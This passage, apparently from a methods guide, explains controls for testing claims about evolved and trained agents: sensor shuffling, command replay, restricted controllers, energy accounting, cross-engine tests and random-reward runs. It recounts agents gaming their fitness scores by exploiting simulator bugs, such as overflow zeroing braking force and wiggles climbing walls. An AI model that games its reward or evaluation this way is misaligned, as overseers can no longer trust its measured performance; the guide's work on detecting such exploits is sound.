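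Shuffling causes a similar problem when inputs are related. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data table in which shuffling one column produces rows describing retired children. In a walking robot, shuffling a foot sensor's readings could combine firm ground contact with a height reading from mid-air. The controller then has to extrapolate to a state that can't exist, so its failure there is weak evidence of how it uses the sensor in ordinary states.

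One remedy, used by Borgonovo and colleagues, is to predict the chosen input from all the others and shuffle only the prediction error, after a transformation that keeps the values in their normal range. This measures the information that only that input supplies, so a sensor that duplicates another will appear unimportant even if the controller uses it constantly.

The other remedy is to retrain without the information. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) recommends training a new model on shuffled data, which is a fairer comparison than deleting an input because the number of inputs stays the same. *LangForce* (2026) applies the idea to a robot model that receives camera images and a written instruction. Across 24 tasks, a version trained with the instruction hidden succeeded on 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the version given the instruction. The retrained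 model had learned to act without the instruction, so the small gap shows that these tasks hardly require language. It does not show whether the original model used its instructions, since a model can use information it does not need.

Testing the original model requires a change that keeps its input close to what it saw in training. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several changes on robot models in a simulated benchmark of household tasks. With every camera black, success fell almost to zero, which could mean that the models use vision or only that the black images confused them. Removing the instruction left the success of one leading model, OpenVLA-OFT, largely unchanged on a set of object-handling tasks. This is stronger evidence, in this case that the model made little use of the instruction, because any confusion from the missing text should have lowered the score.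 When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) adds a test in which the target object is missing. The robot still reached for the place where the salad dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on empty air. Such a model may need its cameras without using them to check that the object is there, so one control can't settle a claim as broad as "it sees".

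A score can also mislead when it stays the same after a sense is removed. In *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, Zou, Scott and colleagues (2021) evolved a controller for a simulated wheeled robot that had to visit four rewards in a maze. They shuffled one type of sensor at a time and found no significant effect on performance. They concluded that performance did not depend on any single type of sense, and that the network's dynamics were the key.

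| What Zou and colleagues shuffled | Mean fitness (maximum 5), with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 ± 0.14 |
| Accelerometer | 3.49 ± 0.16 |
| Proximity sensors | 3.29 ± 0.16 |
| Camera | 3.21 ± 0.17 |
| Connections from sensors to network | 2.93 ± 0.09 |
| Connections within the network | 2.95 ± 0.11 |

The figures better support a weaker conclusion. The ranges with the camera or the proximity sensors shuffled do not overlap with the range for the intact robot, so both senses probably contributed something, even though the differences did not meet the strict significance threshold of 0.0017. One sense may also have compensated for another, which could only be detected by shuffling them in pairs or all together. Scrambling the connections did more damage, but Zou and colleagues reshuffled them at every time step, which would impair almost any network.

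### Replaying the motor commands

An agent can have working senses and still follow a fixed routine. To test for this, an experimenter records every motor command in a successful trial and replays them with the controller disconnected. If the replay does as well as the live controller, the trial did not require the agent to react to what it sensed.

Replaying a controller's recorded commands can show whether it relies on feedback, but the test needs a disturbance. In a deterministic simulator, the same commands from the same start always give the same result, so an exact replay of a successful run succeeds whether or not the original controller used feedback. The replay and the live controller should therefore both face the same small change, such as a push or a shifted starting position.

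*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives the classic demonstration, using Atari games. It describes the Brute, an algorithm that stores the best sequence of actions it has found and replays it. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, nearly twice the 3,501 of DQN, a well-known learning system that takes the screen image as input. The experimenters then added "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute fell to 308 points and DQN only to 3,123. Random starting positions are a weaker test, because the game remains deterministic afterwards and methods like the Brute still do well.

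When a task involves physical contact, replays can fail even if nobody disturbs them. *DexArena* (2026) reports that only 78% of 4,112 successful demonstrations by simulated robot hands succeeded again when replayed with the same software, recorded starting state and recorded commands. The rate was 98% for opening and closing things and 38% for scooping a tomato. Small deviations appeared soon after the start, and tasks with more sustained or repeated contact tended to succeed less often. Undisturbed replays are therefore needed as a baseline. If they succeed only 38% of the time, a replay that fails after a push is poor evidence that the live controller reacted.

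A failed replay also doesn't show whether a robot reacts as it moves or looks once and then moves blindly. In *RESET* (2026), replaying one demonstration succeeded on average 8% of the time when the objects' positions varied. This rules out a single memorised path that works for every layout, but a robot might still succeed by looking at the table once, planning its whole movement and carrying it out without looking again.

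*Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) replayed a recorded demonstration on real robot arms 20 times per task, with the objects put back in approximately their original places.

| Task | Replay succeeded | One trained policy succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping an egg | 100% | 95% |
| Cutting celery | 46% | 50% |
| Peeling a cucumber | 40% | 75% |
| Wiping a plate | 50% | 100% |

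The egg task required no feedback. Wiping and peeling seem to need some information from the current trial, though each peeling replay also had to work on a new cucumber. Even in these tasks, the policy responds to new observations only at intervals. It issues 128 commands at 30 per second before taking in new observations, so each stretch of more than four seconds relies on the visual and touch readings from its start. Replaying single stretches inside an otherwise live trial would show which of these updates matter.

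### Freezing connections that change

Some neural networks keep changing after evolution or training has finished. Their connections strengthen or weaken during the agent's life, usually depending on the activity of the neurons they join. The control for the claim that an agent learns is to stop these changes and measure how much its performance drops.

Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, show that removing learning can give the wrong answer in both directions. They evolved rules for changing the connections in small networks that control simulated running bodies. In one version, the connections changed at every time step, and their strengths rose and fell in a regular cycle. The strongest frequencies in the connections, about 4 and 8 cycles per second, also appeared in the robot's movements. Stopping the changes caused a sharp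 drop in reward. The changing connections seem to have been setting the rhythm of the gait, so the drop is not evidence that the robot had learned anything about its surroundings.

Another version updated its connections less often and averaged the neurons' activity over ten steps. The connections changed quickly at first and then settled, and stopping the updates had little effect. The early changes could still have been essential, because the connections started at random values. *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020) tested this by freezing the connections after different numbers of steps, and found that they needed roughly 30 to 80 steps to reach good values. Freezing at birth and freezing after a minute can lead to opposite conclusions about the same robot, so it is better to try a range of times.

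Settling does not necessarily show learning either, because the connections might reach the same final values whatever happens to the robot, much as a body grows to its adult shape. The food experiment avoids this problem because the poisonous items differ from one life to the next, so the right final behaviour has to depend on experience. Ellefsen and colleagues also turned learning off while they measured what a network knew, so that it could not learn from the test.

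They used a more specific control to test their main claim, that penalising connections helped networks remember one season's foods through the next. They reset the learned connections to random values at every change of season, so networks could still learn within a season but could carry nothing over. They evolved new networks under this rule, so the reset was not new to the networks when they were tested. Without the reset, the median scores had been 0.94 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. With the reset, both were 0.91. The penalty's advantage had therefore depended on networks carrying over what they had learned, as expected if the claim was right.

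A network can learn even when its connections are fixed. *Born to Learn* (2017), a review of evolved networks that change during life, describes networks with loops and fixed connections that kept information in their circulating activity and learned about as well as networks with changing connections. Freezing the connections does not remove this activity, so to remove all memory, an experimenter must also reset the activity. The reset should happen between experiences, because resetting at every time step would also destroy any rhythm the network needs for walking.

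### Replacing the whole controller

A replay keeps the trained controller's commands but removes its sensory input. In a *restricted controller* test, the experimenter replaces the trained controller with the best simple one for the same body. The simple controller is fitted without sensors, so testing it without them doesn't expose it to unfamiliar inputs.

Raffin and colleagues drove each joint of their simulated bodies with an oscillator, a wave that repeats regardless of what the body is doing. The oscillators had about a dozen adjustable numbers and performed comparably to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm whose policies have thousands. SAC, another reinforcement learning algorithm, did better on most tasks. Corrupting a sensor could not affect the oscillators, but random pushes affected them.

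The roboticist Siyuan Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Reward*, turns this kind of comparison into a measurement of bodies. The score is

S(B; C, E, T, Q) = the highest average return R(B, u; E, T) that a search with budget Q finds among controllers u in C.

B is the body, C is the family of allowed controllers, E is the environment with its physical settings, T is the task with its reward, and Q is the search procedure and the number of attempts it may make. Everything after the semicolon can change the result, so Zhang reports all of it with every score.

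Zhang used EvoGym, a simulator of two-dimensional soft robots built from blocks on a five-by-five grid. Some blocks are rigid, some are soft, and some are actuators that lengthen and shorten on command. The three tasks are walking on flat ground (Walker), carrying a box (Carrier) and going down a staircase (DownStepper). An evolutionary algorithm designed the bodies, and PPO trained a controller for each over 600,000 steps. The main analysis covers 874 bodies, or morphologies.

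The chosen family sends a wave through the body. The command to actuator i at time step t is

aᵢ(t) = c + α sin(2πf tΔt + kₓxᵢ + k_y yᵢ + φ₀),

where xᵢ and yᵢ give the actuator's position and Δt is the length of a time step. Zhang fixed the resting length c and the strength α. The search could vary only the frequency f, the two numbers kₓ and k_y that set how the wave travels across the body, and the starting phase φ₀. It tried 48 random combinations, and the reported score is the mean of three such searches.

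For 119 of the bodies, Zhang also tested two simpler families of controller. The constant hold keeps every actuator at one length, and the global oscillator moves them all in unison. Together with the wave and the trained policy, they form a series of increasingly complex controllers.

| Controller | Walker, median score | Carrier, median score | DownStepper, median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hold | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
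| Global oscillator | 1.26 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| Travelling wave | 2.96 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| Trained policy | 6.81 | 1.06 | 3.62 |

The constant hold serves a similar purpose to the motors-off control. Its scores are near zero, so these bodies do not get far by settling or falling. Each extra piece of coordination raises the median, except at the top of the Carrier column, where the trained policy does no better than a blind wave with four adjustable numbers. Training had not levelled off at 600,000 steps, so the policy might outperform the wave with longer training.

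Across the 874 bodies, reward under the trained policy explained 39% of the variation in the wave score on Walker, 33% on Carrier and 10% on DownStepper. Nine measures of body shape usually predicted the score worse than guessing the average, and never much better. Zhang gives the example of two Walker bodies with trained rewards of 10.58 and 10.60. Under the wave, one scored 5.93 and the other 2.12. This pair is an extreme case, but among the Walker bodies in the middle tenth for trained reward, reward varied by only 0.34 while the wave score varied by 2.76.

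### What depends on the simple controller

Before running any checks on the measurement, Zhang wrote down what each had to achieve.

| Check | Required | Walker | Carrier | DownStepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated searches (1 is perfect) | At least 0.80 | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.986 |
| Median gain from doubling the search budget, as a share of the range of scores | Under 5% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
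| Agreement in ranking between the two budgets | At least 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Agreement in ranking after removing the wave's vertical component | At least 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The failure on Walker is serious because a modest change in the wave substantially reorders the same bodies, even though the measurement is repeatable.

An earlier family, which timed each actuator by its number in the program's list instead of its position in the body, gave a similar result. Zhang ranked all 874 bodies under both families, and the rank correlations were only 0.50, 0.53 and 0.63 on the three tasks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some pairs with matching rewards switched order, including the two Walker bodies above. One scored 5.93 to the other's 2.12 under the position-based wave, but 1.66 to the other's 2.06 under the number-based wave.

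Zhang regards both families as defensible. Renumbering a body's actuators changes the commands they receive under the numbered family, and a critic could blame the disagreement on that, but would still have to explain the failed check, in which both waves depend on position. A third family, which Zhang held out for a later test, ranked the bodies much as the wave did, so not every change matters as much. Nobody can tell in advance which changes will matter, so a restricted-controller score can't be interpreted without knowing the family that produced it. Another laboratory can check the claim that "this body scores 5.93 under this wave after 48 attempts", but "this body keeps half its performance without feedback" is incomplete because it omits the family and the number of attempts.

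Zhang expected bodies selected for high wave scores to be easier to build and run, but they tolerated sensor noise, failed actuators and delays no better than bodies selected for reward. Evolving bodies for both wave score and reward produced better-scoring bodies with similar reward in three of five paired runs, one fewer than the threshold Zhang had set in advance. Using the score to choose a body after an ordinary search was more useful. It led to a different body in all eight runs that offered a choice, and reduced reward by at most 0.10 units.

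A trained gait can be real even when the body scores low under the wave. The Walker body that scored only 2.12 under the wave travels as far as its rival under its trained policy. It may need feedback to keep its balance, or a rhythm outside the wave family, or the 48 random attempts may have missed a good setting. The large gap between 2.12 and 10.60 even slightly supports the claim that the controller has learned to walk, because it suggests that the body alone does not produce the walking. A high score does not prove that the walking is real, because a simple wave may exploit a simulator error as easily as a trained policy can.

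## Testing whether the movement depends on simulator errors

A body that passes the motors-off control may still get its speed from faulty physics, because many simulator exploits begin with a motor command, such as a twitch or a kick. An experimenter has to keep the controller the same and change the physics to find these cases.

### How energy appears and forces vanish

A simulator computes motion in small jumps, or time steps. In each one, the program works out the forces on every part of the body and the accelerations they cause, then updates the positions and velocities. The simplest rule for this is Euler's method:

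new position = old position + h × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration

Here h is the length of the step in seconds. The rule treats velocity and acceleration as constant during the step, although both change, which causes an integration error.

A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how these errors can add energy. Its total energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it by 1 + (hω)² at every step of length h, where ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. With steps of 0.001 s, a weight that bounces once a second gains 4% more energy in one second. A weight that bounces ten times a second has about 51 times its initial energy after one second.

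Sims's twitching swimmers benefited from numerical errors in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator first used Euler's method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when the creatures moved very quickly. Testing the simulator on slow paddling would have revealed little of the problem.

Collisions can add energy too, because a simple simulator checks for contact only at the end of each step. Suppose a 1 kg foot is 1 mm above the ground and moving down at 2 m/s. After a step of 0.001 s it is 1 mm below the surface, but after a step of 0.01 s it is 19 mm below. Some simulators push an overlapping body out with a force like that of a compressed spring. If the spring's stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, the spring stores 0.005 joules when the overlap is 1 mm and 1.8 joules when it is 19 mm. The foot did no work to compress the spring, so the simulator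 has added the 1.8 joules, which could lift the foot 18 cm.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of small cells, whose movement depended on a simulator error. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them back up, making the robots vibrate and drift quickly. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Before these changes, a mutation that removed cells also made the physics less accurate, so the experiment compared large and small robots under different simulated physics.

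Sims's jumping creatures exploited another error in collision code, which threw them into the air when they struck the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way.

Overflow can make a simulator record a very large force as zero. A computer sets aside limited space for each number, and in some formats a number that is too large rolls over to zero, like a car's mileage counter. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the braking pressure on them. Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions braked so violently that the force calculation overflowed and sometimes returned zero. The fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, so a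 force of zero got a perfect score.

### Halving the time step

If a score depends on integration error or late collision detection, it should change when the steps get shorter.

1. Replay the saved individual from the same starting state with the original step h, then with h/2 and h/4.
2. Keep the controller's timing fixed in seconds. Otherwise, halving the step also makes the controller react twice as fast.
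3. Disable any rule that lets the body's size or shape determine the step.
4. Repeat from several slightly different starting positions and compare the average scores.

For the weight that bounces ten times a second, the energy after one second falls from 51 times the starting value to about 7 times and then 2.7 times as the time step shortens. A score that keeps dropping like this depends on the time step. The averages matter because contact with the ground magnifies tiny differences, so even a sound gait rarely follows the same path at two different time-step lengths. The check may also miss faults that have little to do with the time step, such as Feldt's overflow or the error in Sims's collision code.

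Each halving of the time step roughly doubles the computing time, so experimenters often run evolution with a coarse step and filter out the worst failures. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial physics engine, a program for simulating motion. They generally used steps of 0.05 s. Some creatures evolved movements too forceful for that step, and errors built up until their parts flew off in all directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the trial if there were too many or if the velocities became extreme. They found similar weaknesses in every engine they tried.

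Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, used a similar filter on simulated robots made of masses and springs. They discarded any robot whose score became infinite or undefined, or jumped sharply between rounds of learning. Such jumps usually meant that the body was unstable and its displacement artificially large. The filter removed less than 0.83% of the robots. Filters like these work well when a simulated body becomes unstable, but they could miss a robot that gained a little free energy at every step, like Cheney's.

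### Keeping an energy account

During any part of a trial, a body can't gain more kinetic energy than the work its actuators do plus the potential energy it releases. *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (2026) expresses this as a rate, requiring that the kinetic plus potential energy of a frictionless system change at exactly the rate at which the control torques supply power. The paper penalizes violations during training, but an experimenter can also check for them afterwards.

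A fuller account includes the energy lost to friction, drag and damping:

unexplained energy = change in kinetic energy + change in potential energy + losses − actuator work

The program calculates actuator work by multiplying each joint's torque by its angular velocity and the time step h, then summing the products over all joints and steps. The product is negative when a motor slows a joint, and it must stay negative in the sum. Potential energy includes gravitational energy and energy stored in springs.

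The numbers below are invented. They describe four 2 kg creatures, with all energies in joules.

| Creature | Kinetic energy | Potential energy | Losses | Actuator work | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps 25 cm | +0.6 | +4.9 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Strikes itself and rises 1.5 m | +4.0 | +29.4 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 27.9 |
| Topples, lowering its centre of gravity by 40 cm | +5.8 | −7.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
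| Vibrates and drifts at a steady speed | 0 | 0 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

The toppling creature passes because falling is physically realistic, so it still needs a motors-off control. The drifting creature shows why the check must count losses. It ends the measured period at the same height and speed as it began, so it appears to have gained no energy and satisfies the simple rule. But friction removed 11 joules while the actuators supplied only 3, so the simulator must have supplied the other 8.

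No simulator accounts for energy exactly. A passive object moving at similar speeds, such as a dropped ball, shows how large an error to expect when nothing is exploiting errors in the physics. Unexplained losses of energy matter as well as unexplained gains. A 10-tonne aircraft landing at 60 m/s has 18 million joules of kinetic energy, so if it stops while the recorded braking force is zero, all of that energy is unaccounted for.

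The energy account can balance even when the physics is badly wrong. On flat ground, Strgar and colleagues stopped each mass when it touched the surface, so feet never slipped. They warn that on other surfaces this rule would give robots "gecko-like abilities" to cross vertical and upside-down surfaces. For rough terrain, they used a different friction model. A foot that sticks to a wall gains no energy from it, so only a test that changes the friction would expose the error.

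### Adding noise and Jakobi's minimal simulations

A noise check varies features the behaviour should not depend on, such as the exact friction, limb mass or ground stiffness. The experimenter draws new values from a realistic range at the start of each trial and plots the score against them. If a gait works at a friction coefficient of 0.80 but fails at 0.78 and 0.82, it probably depends on a quirk of the simulation.

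Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, built this variation into evolution. A *minimal simulation* models only the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, which Jakobi calls the base set. Everything else in the simulation is an implementation aspect, included only because the program needs some value. Implementation aspects change so much from trial to trial that a controller relying on them can't score well consistently. The base set varies too, but only enough to cover likely errors in the model. Fitness is the average over several trials, so evolution favours controllers that ignore the implementation aspects and tolerate small errors in the base set.

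The noise has to differ between trials as well as within them. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues added the same high level of noise to every trial. The controllers evolved to use this noise and then failed on the real robot, where there was less of it.

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. It had to drive down a corridor past a lamp on one side, remember the side, and turn that way at a T-junction. The simulation represented the junction as two separate corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program turned it through 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. This put a solid wall behind the robot, where a real junction has an opening, so the program made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. The corridors' width varied from 13 to 23 cm.

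Evolution in simulation took about four hours, compared with an estimated 17 months of continuous running on a real robot. One of the evolved networks then drove the real Khepera in 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths, and performed the task satisfactorily every time. The narrowest corridor, at 11 cm, was outside the range used in the simulation. These trials are strong evidence that the controller did not depend on simulator errors, but weaker evidence of how reliably the method works, because they all used the same network.

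For a harder test, Jakobi used a robot with a camera that had to steer towards a white triangle and away from a white square. Controllers that other researchers had evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable under limited lighting conditions but failed completely when a set of flashing lamps, known as the "disco lights", was on. In Jakobi's minimal simulation, noise made the brightness of the floor and ceiling useless to a controller, which could rely only on the shapes being brighter than the walls. Jakobi reports that the resulting controllers were extremely robust on the real robot with the lamps flashing. However, because of the noise, the network design from the earlier experiments never produced a reliable controller in this simulation, and Jakobi had to replace it.

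In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi describes an eight-legged robot with 16 motors. Simulating everything it might do, including tangling its legs, would be very difficult, so Jakobi modelled only the physics of successful walking and penalised controllers that let the robot become unstable or drag its belly. After about 3,500 generations, or 14 hours, the controllers made the real robot walk, turn away from nearby objects and back away from those it hit. Jakobi calls this result a "bald statement of fact" because the robot had no sensors to record its leg movements. The simulation needed no added variation, so its success supports modelling only the relevant physics but does not test the effect of adding noise.

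### Repeating the trial in a second engine

One check is to run the saved controller in a second physics engine, which is unlikely to contain the same bugs. The experimenter first rebuilds the body there with the same masses, joints, motors and control timing. An example of such a bug comes from the video game *NERO*, where robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the game's engine.

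The second engine needs its own test with a controller already known to work. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) did this with a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D in the MuJoCo engine. An existing policy scored 0.942 out of 1 for walking, and standing still scored 0.069, so the test could distinguish walking from merely staying upright.

Singh tested policies trained in learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict a robot's next state from its recent ones. Every simulator Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in MuJoCo. A learned simulator registers a fall only if a network predicts one, and the published recording Singh started from contains 200 seconds of trotting and no examples of a fall.

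A simulator can become more accurate on average and still produce policies that fail. Singh trained 18 copies of a published learned simulator a little further on data from MuJoCo. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed, whereas the original had produced policies that walked. A policy therefore still needs to be tested outside the simulator that produced it, even if that simulator has good average accuracy.

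*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou et al., 2025) measured how often policies for a simulated humanoid robot still succeed when moved to a different physics engine. The robot had to copy 14 recorded motions, and an attempt failed if at any moment its body parts were on average more than 0.5 m from their correct positions.

| Trained in | Success in IsaacGym | Success in IsaacSim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
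|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

Policies trained in all three engines at once succeeded 56.4% of the time in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. Lei and colleagues emphasise the gain of 52.8 percentage points over training in IsaacSim alone, but the gain over IsaacGym alone was only 6.4 points.

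Adding noise inside one engine is a narrower test, because the integration method and contact handling stay the same. On one of the motions, policies trained in IsaacGym with randomised physical parameters succeeded in MuJoCo 10% of the time, while those trained in three engines always succeeded. Lei and colleagues also trained policies in several engines with randomised parameters, then ran them on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. They report that every deployment succeeded, but give no measurements of how closely the robot followed the motions.

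### Building the robot

A physical robot's movement can't come from integration error, but the experiment still needs a control. Strgar and colleagues evolved flat robots whose springs lengthened and shortened, then chose to build a design with only two active springs per face. They 3D-printed it as two parallel layers and used metal-alloy springs that expand when an electric current heats them. The simulated robot moved forwards 0.6 body lengths in five cycles of its springs, and the real one moved 0.8.

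The experimenters then replaced one of the active springs with a passive one, and the robot stopped travelling. To help it move, they added 9 g to its front. It then moved backwards, covering 0.4 body lengths in five cycles. The forward movement therefore depended on the evolved arrangement of springs, not just on having a shaking body of that shape. Adding the same 9 g to the intact robot would have made the comparison cleaner, since the backward movement followed both the spring replacement and the added weight.

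The real robot had no neural network. People switched its springs on and off by hand to imitate the pattern from the simulation, so the test supports the claim that the body and rhythm produce movement, but not the claim that the controller uses feedback. The difference between 0.6 and 0.8 also shows that the simulation was inaccurate. But if free energy from simulator errors had been driving the simulated robot, the real one should have moved more slowly, and it moved faster.

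### When a gait fails to transfer

A gait that works in two engines, or in a simulator and on a real robot, probably does not depend on a bug in one of them. Failure is harder to interpret, because some gaits that don't exploit a bug still fail when the new engine models friction, motors or contact differently. In Lei and colleagues' tests, between 28% and 96% of attempts failed after a change of engine, and it is unlikely that so many of the policies were exploiting bugs.

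*SKooP* (2026) trained policies for a legged robot in Isaac Gym, which by default ignores the extra inertia that a motor's spinning rotor adds to a joint. The policies failed in MuJoCo when rotor inertia was also set to zero. When it was set to 0.005 kg m², none of the reported trials failed, although the robot turned less accurately than before. The gait was sound, and the first test was misleading because it copied Isaac Gym's settings exactly.

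Adjusting the second engine can also hide a real weakness. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), a four-legged robot running the same policy swung from side to side in Isaac Gym and slid its feet in MuJoCo. Tuning MuJoCo's friction reduced the sliding, but the paper attributes the improvement to unrealistic grip rather than a more robust policy.

A result may also fail to transfer to another simulator because it was a fluke. *PhySA* (2026) tried to make a simulated humanoid move more smoothly, and one run in MuJoCo reduced joint acceleration by 59.5%. Three new runs in MuJoCo reduced it by an average of only 7.2%, and three later runs in the Isaac simulator reduced it by an average of 2.2%. Neither average was statistically significant. Most of the gain had disappeared before the simulator changed, so it is worth repeating a result in the original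 simulator before attributing a failure to transfer to differences in physics.

If the result does repeat there, the experimenter can change the second engine's settings one at a time. If a physically realistic value restores the gait, as rotor inertia did in *SKooP*, the fault was probably in the model. The gait is more likely to be an exploit if it works only with the original engine's time step or contact rules, especially if its energy account there doesn't balance.

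## Training on a meaningless reward or without selection

The controls described so far test a finished controller, so they can't show whether the fitness function or reward produced its behaviour. To test that, an experimenter repeats the training with a random score in place of the real one. If the controller improves just as much, the information in the real score did not cause the improvement.

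This control takes a lot of compute because it requires a new run, not just a new trial. In the best-known language-model experiment of this kind, each run used eight A100 GPUs for about 24 hours.

### Choosing parents at random

In a standard evolutionary algorithm, the score affects only which individuals become parents. A *random-selection control* gives every individual the same chance of becoming a parent and keeps the mutation rules, population size, environment and number of generations unchanged. The program still scores every individual, but only so that the experimenter can compare the control's score curve with the real run's. Children still inherit from their parents, so mutations build up over the generations as they do in the real run.

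A score can rise without selection because mutations can favour one direction. In an invented example, a program adds blocks to creatures more often than it removes them. Bodies grow taller even when parents are chosen at random, and tall bodies cover more ground when they fall. The population's average distance rises from 0.2 m to 0.9 m under random selection and to 1.1 m under real selection. Most of the rise under real selection therefore came from the mutation rule, although without the random-selection run it could be mistaken for adaptation.

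A fair comparison uses either the population average for both runs or the best score among the same number of individuals from each, because the highest of 200 noisy scores overstates performance even when nothing has adapted.

Random selection does not detect exploits, because it tests whether the score caused a change, not whether the designers wanted that change. The robot that flew at Tsukuba, for example, would probably have been rare in a population whose parents were chosen at random, and the experimenter would have concluded, correctly, that selection produced the flying.

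### Neutral shadows in artificial life

Artificial life models, which simulate evolving organisms in software, often have no fitness function to replace. In John Holland's model Echo, for instance, agents reproduce once they have gathered enough resources, so selection arises from the simulated world itself. For such systems, Mark Bedau and colleagues used a *neutral shadow*, a second population in which births and deaths happen at the same times as in the real one, but the agents that reproduce or die are picked at random. In the shadow, an agent's genes therefore have no effect on how long it lives or how often it reproduces.

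The comparison uses a count called evolutionary activity. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, defined two of its summary statistics. In the simplest version, each component, such as a gene or a species, has a counter aᵢ that goes up by one at every time step in which the component exists. Cumulative activity is the sum of the counters, and mean cumulative activity divides that sum by the diversity D, the number of different components present:

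mean cumulative activity = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_D) / D

A useful component tends to persist and build up a high count, but a useless one can do the same by luck. The shadow shows how high the counts can get by luck alone. The experimenter plots the distribution of counts in both populations and takes the point where the curves cross as a threshold. Counts above it are more common in the real model than in the shadow, so a component that passes it has probably survived because it was useful. The rate at which components pass the threshold is another statistic, called new activity.

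*Ecolab*, a model of evolving ecosystems, shows why the threshold should be set by comparison with a shadow. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that earlier studies had used an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals, but that the real and shadow curves crossed at 50. Between 10 and 50 the curves were nearly equal, so the earlier studies had counted lucky species as adapted ones. Ecolab's shadow differs slightly from the one above. At each step, the program shuffles the population changes of all the real species and assigns them to the shadow species.

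*Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, by Bedau, Snyder and Packard, is the primary paper on the full method. They combined diversity, new activity and mean cumulative activity to classify evolving systems by whether adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. They applied the scheme to Echo, Echo's neutral shadow and the fossil record. The fossil record is the hardest to interpret because nobody can rerun life on Earth without selection.

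A count above the threshold is only indirect evidence that a component is useful. A useless gene that sits beside a valuable one spreads with it and passes the threshold too. The shadow can't correct for this because it has no valuable genes.

### Coin-flip rewards for a language model

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of random selection is a reward decided by a coin flip. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, a different team from the Shao and colleagues who audited agent benchmarks, applied this control to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available model specialised for mathematics. They used an algorithm called GRPO. For each training problem the model writes a group of 16 responses, and each response i receives a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

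Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In a group of four, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all the rewards are equal, the group has no effect.

Ordinary rewards give positive advantages to correct answers, whereas coin-flip rewards assign them regardless of correctness. The effects of coin-flip rewards cancel on average even when the model usually answers correctly, because most of the rewarded responses and most of the penalised ones are then correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) proves that such rewards carry no information about correctness, so training would proceed identically with a different answer key.

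The model still improved with random rewards. It began at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. After 300 training steps, it had gained 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones. Changing the chance of a reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1% gave similar gains at different speeds, but the model did not change when it never received a reward.

Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding any answer in the required box, which added 13.8 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong one, which added 24.1. Neither reward is a proper random control. The box reward teaches the format, and a wrong answer may be close to the right one, so that rewarding it reinforces mostly sound reasoning. Even a little information can matter. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, measure how much of it survives a faulty checker:

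J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

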